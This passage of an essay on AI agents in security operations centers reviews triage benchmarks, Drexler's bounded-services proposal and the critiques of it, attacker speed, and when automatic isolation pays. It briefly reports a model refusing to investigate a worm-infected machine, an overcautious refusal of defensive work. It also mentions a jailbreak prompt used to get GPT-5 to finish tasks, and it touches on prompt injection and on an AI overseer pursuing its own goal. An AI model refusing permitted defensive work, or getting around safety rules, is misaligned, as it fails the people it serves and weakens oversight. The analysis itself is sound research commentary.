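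The division into roles may not have caused the improvement. CORTEX used 5.7 times as many tokens as the single agent with tools, and its specialists had criteria tuned to each kind of alert. It is unclear whether the single agent had the same criteria. CORTEX also had a lower false-positive rate (14.2% compared with 24.9%), but Wei and colleagues base this rate on wrong "no action" verdicts, which most researchers would call missed attacks. Four of the seven CORTEX researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company.

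Radiant Security and Dropzone AI also sell AI investigators and, according to Wei and colleagues, advertise complete investigations and large gains in speed. A buyer cannot tell from these claims how many attacks a product misses or whether several agents would do better than one.

### How one model came to close real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, compared designs more closely. They built a test, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of records from a staged attack through a SIEM. Their sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Each investigation begins with one alert, and the agent must search the SIEM for any further evidence. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, investigated every alert in five ways.

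| Approach | How the model works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40% |
| ReAct | Chooses each of up to five searches after reading the last result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticizes its own decision and revises it | 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, answers its own checking questions and revises its decision | 70% |

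Every approach in the study missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest approach used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert, and was the most accurate, with an F1 of 0.744. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 tokens per alert and had an F1 of 0.371. The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine are derived from other counts in the study.

Many of the missed attacks followed empty searches. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Yet finding no records was almost no indication of whether an alert was an attack. Across the five approaches, the model closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them, or 18.4%, were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Empty searches explain only some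 of the misses, because the other 391 came after at least one search had returned records.

Self-review made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. Most of Self-Refine's new errors came from escalating harmless alerts that the model had correctly closed, while Chain-of-Verification often closed attacks that the model had correctly escalated. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model found no new record and only reinterpreted what was already in its context, including the reasoning behind its first decision.

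ReAct also averaged fewer successful searches before closing an alert (0.92) than before escalating one (1.24), even though nobody may look at a closed alert again.

Since the approaches often missed different alerts, a center might run all five and escalate any alert that at least one of them flagged, much as CORTEX does with its workflows. This would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts but also escalated 143 harmless ones. The resulting F1 of about 0.70 is lower than that of Direct-Prompt alone.

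### Four roles and a shared ledger

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these errors. It has four roles:

- The Strategist chooses up to five searches per round, then commits to a proposed verdict and cites the evidence for it.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary code with no language model, and it records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed.
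- The Adversary checks the proposed verdict against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. It may object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something important is missing, but it cannot search for itself.
- The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection. It then closes the alert, escalates it or orders another round, up to a limit of three.

They communicate through a shared ledger, where they can add entries but not change old ones. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either evidence of an innocent explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify stopping, and a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

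In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an automated attack. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge closed the alert, and the logins were in fact harmless.

On the same model and 1,247 alerts as the five earlier approaches, AIDA missed seven attack alerts, or 3.1% of them, and scored an F1 of 0.958. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with between 8.5% and 14.0% for the earlier approaches. Each alert took about 34,000 tokens and cost 11 cents. Chain-of-Verification cost almost the same, so AIDA's better results did not come simply from using more computing power.

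### A shortcut that beats AIDA

The attack alerts in the sample were much less varied than their number suggests. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225, and neither rule produced a harmless alert. Someone who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms:

F1 = (2 × 220) ÷ (2 × 220 + 0 false alarms + 5 misses) ≈ 0.989

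The two rules score 0.989, beating AIDA's 0.958 without any AI. The comparison is unfair to AIDA, because nobody could have chosen those rules without first seeing the answers. At another company, the same rules might raise an alert whenever a customer's browser sent a malformed request. Still, because such a crude method can score so well, a high score on this sample is weak evidence of skill at investigation.

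Nearly all the attack alerts also came from two scans. A search for hidden web folders caused 126, and a scan for flaws in WordPress, a program for building websites, caused 94. A SOC could have grouped these into two cases. Direct-Prompt escalated 133 of these alerts, so an analyst would have heard about both scans despite its 40.4% miss rate. The other five attack alerts included two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. AIDA and Direct-Prompt each caught one of the five.

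Tsegai and colleagues then ran AIDA on a second staged attack with the same instructions. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. This is better evidence that AIDA works beyond the first scenario, but the study gives no results for the other approaches on the second attack, so it doesn't show whether AIDA would beat them there.

In AIDA's one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had tried only once, and the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same incomplete evidence and reached the same wrong conclusion, which shows a limit of AIDA's review. Alert filters have the same problem when two stages rely on the same data.

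### How much the extra roles added

In the main test, the Judge correctly overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals to escalate harmless alerts. But it never overturned a proposal to close a real attack alert, so the Strategist's proposals missed the same seven attack alerts as the full system. The proposals would have raised 43 false alarms instead of the full system's 12 and scored about 0.90, still far above the 0.744 of the best earlier approach. The Judge also never ordered a second round, so AIDA's method for collecting missing evidence went unused.

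Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks. They kept the Executor and the ledger throughout.

| Roles in use | F1 | False alarms | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 0.917 | 5 | 4 | 6,737 |
| Strategist, with the Adversary deciding | 0.895 | 9 | 3 | 14,589 |
| Strategist, with the Judge deciding | 0.946 | 4 | 2 | 15,383 |
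| All three | 0.952 | 1 | 4 | 36,988 |

The difference between the Strategist alone and the full system could be due to chance. The clearest result is that a reviewer whose job is to object escalates too much to have the final say. The Adversary and Judge together cost about $7 for each false alarm they removed, at the token price in the main test. That may be worthwhile if each false alarm would otherwise take an analyst ten minutes.

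Most of the improvement must therefore come from something the Strategist had by itself, most likely its instructions. Under these, the model should treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm, try different searches when the first ones find little, and consider that the alert itself may be the only evidence when an attacker is scanning. The last instruction suits the sample well because scans caused nearly all of its attack alerts. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same staged attack. The Executor also clearly distinguishes searches that find nothing from searches that fail, which may have helped.

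A fairer test would give one agent the same instructions and token budget as the full system. For example, the test could run the Strategist five times on each alert and take the majority verdict, which would use slightly fewer tokens than AIDA. Neither this study nor the CORTEX study includes such a comparison.

The choice of model mattered more than the number of roles. AIDA scored 0.952 on the 300 alerts with both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that companies can run on their own machines. It scored 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large as the Qwen model.

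### What a better procedure does for one agent

Dividing the task can help even when one agent does all the work. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 models on SIABench, a set of 25 incidents and 229 questions from websites that train junior analysts. In each of four kinds of investigation, GPT-5's accuracy was 11 to 15 percentage points higher when it received the questions one at a time instead of all at once. Telling a model to reason before each action helped older models but made no significant difference to GPT-5. Newer models may therefore need less imposed structure, and they may no longer make some of the mistakes GPT-4.1 made on ALERT-BENCH.

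The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered an average of 82% of the questions about each incident, but got everything right in only eight of the 25. One failure often caused others. For instance, if an agent could not extract a malicious PDF from a recording of network traffic, it could not answer any later question about the file. The agents also had the questions chosen for them, which is help that an investigator in a SOC would lack.

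On two other sets of triage tasks, GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts and 34 of 35 alerts correctly. Jajodia and colleagues supplied a short recording of network traffic with each alert, whereas agents in ALERT-BENCH had to find the relevant records themselves. Models did much worse on the threat reports in CyberSOCEval and the log searches in ExCyTIn-Bench, but neither test involves giving a simple verdict on an alert.

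Wang and colleagues gave single agents a larger job in SecRespond, the test that includes the cryptocurrency-mining server. An agent receives a copy of the hacked machine's disk, the alerts and the security scan results, and has to reconstruct the intrusion and plan the repairs. None of the 23 models fully handled any of the ten machines.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for detection and repair planning, 72.4%. But it refused to work on a machine infected by a self-spreading program, and the average leaves that machine out. If the refusal counted as zero, its score would be about 65%, below the 68% of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. A SOC would have to consider such refusals when choosing a model, as Hugging Face did during its own investigation. Jajodia and colleagues got GPT-5 to complete all their incidents only by using a prompt designed to bypass its safety rules.

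The agents in SecRespond detected less when they had no alert to follow. On average, they earned 75.4% of the detection points for malicious files, processes and addresses, which tend to trigger alerts, but only 58.8% for the attacker's ways of surviving a restart or cleanup, which often trigger none. Their repair plans were weaker still, with GPT-5.5 scoring 71% for detection and 36% for planning. A typical plan would stop the malicious program but leave out replacing stolen passwords or checking that the company's own services still worked.

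The researchers then gave some agents a written routine for investigating a machine and organizing the repairs. They based it on the experience of an incident response team and left out anything specific to the ten machines. Claude Opus 4.7's score for detecting ways of surviving a cleanup rose from 68% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's planning score on the mining server rose from 26% to 83%. Both gains are larger than any from AIDA's extra reviewers, and they required no second agent.

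But the routine lowered the detection scores of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, by 11 or 12 points on two of the machines. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model stopped investigating once it had finished the routine, although the attacker had left traces that the routine did not cover.

### Other reasons to limit an agent's role

A developer can improve one limited role without rebuilding the rest of the system. In *I²C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) did this for alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it fails. Their system has four agents: one collects the initial evidence, another chooses the next question or gives a verdict, a third finds the answers, and a fourth checks the conclusion. They trained only the agent that chooses the questions, a small model that a company can run without sending confidential records to an outside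 provider.

The researchers trained this agent on one public set of attack records and tested it on another, collected separately. It raised false alarms on 4.9% of harmless alerts, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini. This is evidence that training a specialist can improve results, at least for one kind of attack, but not that four agents work better than one.

A limited role can also make a model's behavior easier to predict. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) use one model in three roles. The first investigates by choosing from four preset database queries, sometimes writing one of its own, and searching other logs for keywords. The second summarizes the evidence, and the third gives the verdict or asks for one more round. They found the verdicts significantly more accurate than those of the same model without the workflow. But they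 tested it on only two half-hour sets of logs from one web server, one recorded during an attack and one without. Repeating the test many times on those logs can show whether the system is consistent, but not how well it would handle other attacks.

Limiting what an agent can do also reduces the harm an attacker can cause by planting misleading text in the records it reads. In AIDA, only the Executor has access to the SIEM, and it gives the Strategist a short list of searches to choose from. A misled Strategist could still propose the wrong verdict, but it could not disable an account or delete a record. Developers can restrict a single agent in the same way, as the South Florida researchers did by limiting the Companion to read-only tools.

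## Can limited components defend a network without an agent in command?

AIDA divides the work of judging one alert among several roles. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a similar division could handle any work people do, including defending a whole society against hostile AI. The report responds to researchers who expected advanced AI to be a single agent pursuing its own goals.

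### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler thinks of AI systems as providing services, which typically deliver a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. His main example is translation. A translation system may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text. It would gain nothing by acquiring more computers or stopping people from switching it off.

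Larger jobs need many services, some of which coordinate the others. In medical research, separate systems could model biological processes, run experiments and manage projects, while doctors, patients and regulators keep their own roles. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one agent, because they can automate its parts step by step.

His plan for security has four parts:

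1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defenses before a real attacker has comparable abilities.
2. Defenders deploy what they learned, with far more resources than they expect to need.
3. Surveillance sets an upper limit on what untrusted parties could do.
4. Security services block threats, preferably by mild measures.

Drexler is writing mainly about physical security, and he admits that his sketch raises more questions than he can explore. A company has fewer advantages than the society he imagines, because its engineers can rehearse attacks but cannot outspend every attacker or watch attackers prepare. Drexler also mentions operating systems with mathematically provable security, but such a proof would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the system would be working as designed.

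He separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Competition pushes people to let machines make tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares, because delay can mean losing. He expects senior people to keep the strategic decisions, since a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer them several excellent options. Those people can also approve instant reactions in advance. In a SOC, managers could spend a month discussing whether software may isolate any laptop that starts encrypting files, and the software could then apply their decision in seconds.

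### Why an agent might do better

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern disputes a related 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's "tool" calculates the best action and displays it for a person to consider, whereas an "agent" carries it out itself. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. Suppose an EDR takes three minutes to raise an alert, which then waits 15 minutes in a queue. An analyst reads it for ten minutes, a manager takes five to approve isolating the laptop, and the EDR takes one more to isolate it. Instantaneous software would save only four of these 34 minutes, while removing the people would save 30.

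People can also make the result worse. Gwern describes chess teams of a person and a program in which the person's choices at first improved the team's play, but from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial caused a mild version of this problem when they rejected some of the agent's correct warnings.

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns better when it can choose its actions. For example, a medical trial that can stop once its results are clear needs fewer patients than one of fixed size. An agent can also behave like a tool by only giving answers, so he reasons that it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

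The hunter in the backup case supports the point about finding things out, because each query depended on the previous result. But those queries only read records, so they are a much weaker reason to let an investigator shut down servers than to let it choose its own searches. Some disruptive actions also yield evidence, as when isolating a laptop pushes an intruder to reveal a second foothold. Learning when to act is harder, because an agent learns partly from its mistakes and no company would let an agent practice on the company's only login server.

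In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo accepts that AI services will probably replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that surpasses people at nearly everything. His main doubt is about combining these services, because he thinks powerful ones are hard to make safe individually and weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

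Ngo gives the example of writing his comments on Drexler's ideas. He had to keep an overall impression of those ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he does not see how separate services could share that work. An incident lead has a similar problem, because a bank account number changed on Thursday may change what a login dismissed on Monday means. Ngo also expects systems that learn their own internal structure to outperform systems whose parts and connections people have to specify or understand.

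Whatever combines the services needs a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out complex plans. Ngo worries that such an overseer might have its own goal and use the services to pursue it. He also expects companies to remove people who no longer add anything, such as a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice. The remaining systems might then merge into one with an open-ended goal like maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

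### Limiting roles instead of knowledge

In a later essay, Drexler calls his preferred arrangement an open agency. Models propose several plans, other models criticize them, and agents with budgets and schedules carry out the chosen steps. Applied to the laptop case, it might look like this:

| Role | Work | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers | Suggest plans, such as isolating one laptop or all five that received the attachment | Cannot carry out a plan |
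| Critics | Look for unnecessary or missing steps | Cannot approve a plan |
| Incident lead | Chooses a plan | Cannot shut down payments alone |
| Executors | Isolate the machines in the plan | Cannot touch other machines |
| Monitors | Check whether the attack has stopped | Can only report |

Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One very capable model could read everything about the attack and still have permission only to propose a plan. This answers Ngo's writing example well, because nobody has to divide the understanding. Drexler also accepts that single agents may be efficient and safe for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving a car.

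The reply is weaker on oversight. Critics add little when they rely on the same incomplete evidence as the proposers, as AIDA's reviewers did the one time it missed the second attack. Gwern also cites the concern that an AI's summary might leave out an important drawback of the plan it recommends. Splitting up work can also hide its purpose from the component doing it, as Anthropic reported in November 2025.

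An open agency also doesn't remove the pressure to save time by dropping the incident lead. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later synthesis of his articles, still favors structured workflows over autonomous agents with their own agendas. Whether companies will accept the cost and delay of such workflows may depend on how much their competitors gain by cutting them.

### What a SOC can show

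An ordinary SOC supports part of Drexler's argument. Components with narrow tasks do much of the daily work, and an incident lead can direct them without unlimited power over the network. "Command" combines an overall view of the attack with the authority to act on it, and a company can separate the two. Ngo's point about work that can't be divided applies to the overall view, but most of the danger comes from the authority to act.

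But people set a SOC's goals and combine its results, so its successes cannot show that limited components would defend a network if nobody formed an overall view. People also do work that is not in their job descriptions, like the analyst who turned around to ask his manager about an alert. A company that replaced each employee with an AI component built from the job description would lose this help, perhaps without knowing it had relied on it.

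A SOC also cannot show whether an AI agent in command would do better or worse. Testing that would require comparing similar networks under similar attacks, some with one agent in charge and others with separate roles. The attackers would have to be free to change their methods, since a fixed series of attacks would favor whichever design the developers had prepared for it.

### How fast intruders spread

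The case for acting without a person depends heavily on speed. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to another, an interval called "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports that data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion.

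CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when they look fast. The average also leaves out intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine, because they had no breakout time. And an average doesn't show how much the cases differ. If half of intruders took eight minutes and half took 50, the average would be 29, but a team that needed 20 minutes would be in time for only the slower half.

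An even shorter figure, from Google's incident response business Mandiant, instead measures how quickly some criminals who break in hand their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware during the original infection, so the second group has its tools in place almost at once, but it may take much longer to reach another machine.

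The 22-second figure also applies to a minority of attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports such handoffs in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. They still matter for triage, because an analyst who leaves a minor infection until the afternoon can no longer assume that a more dangerous group will need hours to take it over.

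Mandiant bases its figures on its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, a service it sells. Like public breach reports, these figures tend to leave out intrusions that companies stopped early. The median dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being discovered, rose from 11 to 14 days, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary by Positive Technologies, another security vendor. Mandiant links the increase to spies and insiders who try to stay hidden. Faster isolation would do little against them unless something first raised an alert.

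Even with these limits, the figures suggest that some common targets are slow. Meeting Capita's one-hour target would be too late to stop an intruder who broke out in 29 minutes. But the attacker who breached Capita took more than four hours to log in with an administrator account, so a person would have had time to intervene.

Isolating a laptop may be too urgent to wait for an analyst. A person can usually decide later whether to rebuild it and whom to notify, and work out who was responsible. Isolating the laptop first can give that person more time. The decision whether to watch a suspected spy is harder to postpone, because automatic isolation would rule out watching before anyone had considered it. A company that expects spies might exempt a few closely watched machines from automatic isolation.

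### Four levels of authority

A company can give a component different amounts of authority, whether the component is a playbook, an AI agent or a junior analyst.

| Authority | Example | What could go wrong | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the mail logs | Private data leaks, or the search misses the evidence | Let it choose searches within limits |
| Recommend | Propose isolating a laptop | A person follows bad advice | Require evidence with the proposal |
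| Take a reversible action | Isolate the laptop | An employee cannot work until someone reconnects it | Allow it on machines where a mistake is cheap |
| Take an irreversible action | Erase the laptop's disk | Files and evidence disappear | Require a person's approval |

Karnofsky's tool would have only the first two levels. The third level allows a useful compromise where software acts first and a person reviews the action soon afterwards. The reviewer no longer delays the isolation but can still end it. Unlike with a playbook's approval step, the main risk from a tired analyst is that someone stays cut off too long.

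An action can have lasting effects even if the technical change is reversible. Software can reconnect a hospital's login server in a minute, but that doesn't undo the effects of an hour in which doctors could not open patients' records. The means of reversal also has to survive the action. If a playbook disables every administrator account, there may be nobody left who can enable them again. The EDR in the laptop case can still reverse the isolation because it keeps its own connection to the machine.

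### When is isolation worth the cost?

The comparison that responders made in the stolen-password case can also serve as a rule for automatic isolation. If p is the probability of an attack, isolate when:

p × loss avoided > (1 − p) × cost of a false isolation

Suppose p is 15%, about the share of alerts that were real after the context check in the earlier filtering example. Suppose also that isolating a machine during a real attack avoids a $50,000 loss. A false isolation costs $2,000 for a laptop and $500,000 for the central server every employee needs to log in.

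| | Laptop | Central login server |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | 0.15 × $50,000 = $7,500 | 0.15 × $50,000 = $7,500 |
| Expected cost of a mistake | 0.85 × $2,000 = $1,700 | 0.85 × $500,000 = $425,000 |
| Decision | Isolate | Do not isolate |
| Isolation pays if p is above | About 4% | About 91% |

The same alert therefore justifies isolating the laptop but not the server. The result for the server depends on using the same loss for both machines. That may be unrealistic, because an intruder who controls the login server could take over accounts throughout the company. If isolating the server avoided a loss of $5 million, the expected benefit would be $750,000 and the rule would favor isolation.

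The rule leaves out the option of waiting for a person. Suppose an analyst could settle the question in 20 minutes without error, and let q be the chance that a real attacker would cause the full loss in that time. Waiting is cheaper when:

p × q × loss avoided < (1 − p) × cost of a false isolation

For the laptop, waiting therefore makes sense only if q is below about 23%. For the server, waiting is always cheaper if the loss is $50,000, but if the loss is $5 million, it is cheaper only when q is below about 57%. To decide, companies would need to know how many attackers spread within 20 minutes, and they can't work that out from an average breakout time of 29 minutes.

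Treating related alerts as separate intrusions can also mislead. In the filtering example, about 59 alerts a day remained after the context check, and about 50 of them were false. If each alert caused a different laptop to be isolated, the false ones would cost $100,000 a day. If all the true alerts came from one intrusion, isolating those laptops would avoid only one $50,000 loss. The company would lose money even though the rule approved every isolation. Software should therefore group related alerts before applying the rule, or look for further evidence that would raise p.

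### Who supplies the numbers?

Security engineers can estimate p from analysts' past verdicts on similar alerts. But if analysts wrongly closed some real attacks, the estimate will be too low. A language model's claim to be 95% confident can't replace this estimate until someone has checked how often such claims are correct.

The people who use a machine know more about the cost of isolating it. Isolating a finance laptop may cost $2,000 on most days, but far more on the afternoon its owner has to approve salaries. System owners can record such dates in advance, but someone has to keep the record up to date.

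Estimating the loss avoided also requires deciding whose losses count. In the Capita breach, much of the potential harm fell on people outside the company. From their point of view, a manager who counts only the company's expenses will underestimate the loss avoided. An AI model could help estimate the harm, but the company's leaders, and sometimes its regulators, have to decide how much weight to give outsiders' losses.

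An attacker can also exploit fixed values. If he learns that suspicious logins trigger automatic isolation, he might create such logins on hundreds of machines to make the company shut itself down. Engineers could have the software pause and call a person after ten isolations in an hour. But a real ransomware attack could reach that limit within minutes, when automatic isolation would be most useful, so the person on call must be able to lift the limit at once. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading went wrong, to show how hard it can be for people to understand such a problem before the losses mount.

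### Automatic containment in real breaches

The Irish breach gives some support for letting software act first. EDR blocked the ransomware at the Department of Health, while the health service had set its antivirus software only to monitor.

An automatic action can also fail to contain an attack. This happened at the Irish hospital whose antivirus software failed to quarantine the files and, by the company's own account, at Capita. A component that acts automatically therefore needs to check whether its action worked and call someone if it didn't.

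None of these cases provides a rate of false isolations, which a company needs to judge its settings. A company could measure its own rate by randomly dividing its office laptops into two groups. Software would isolate suspicious machines immediately in one group and ask an analyst first in the other. The company could then compare false isolations, the time employees spent disconnected and how many intrusions spread. Because real intrusions are rare, one company would learn mostly about false isolations. Many companies would have to run the same trial and pool their results to find out how much spread the faster response prevents.
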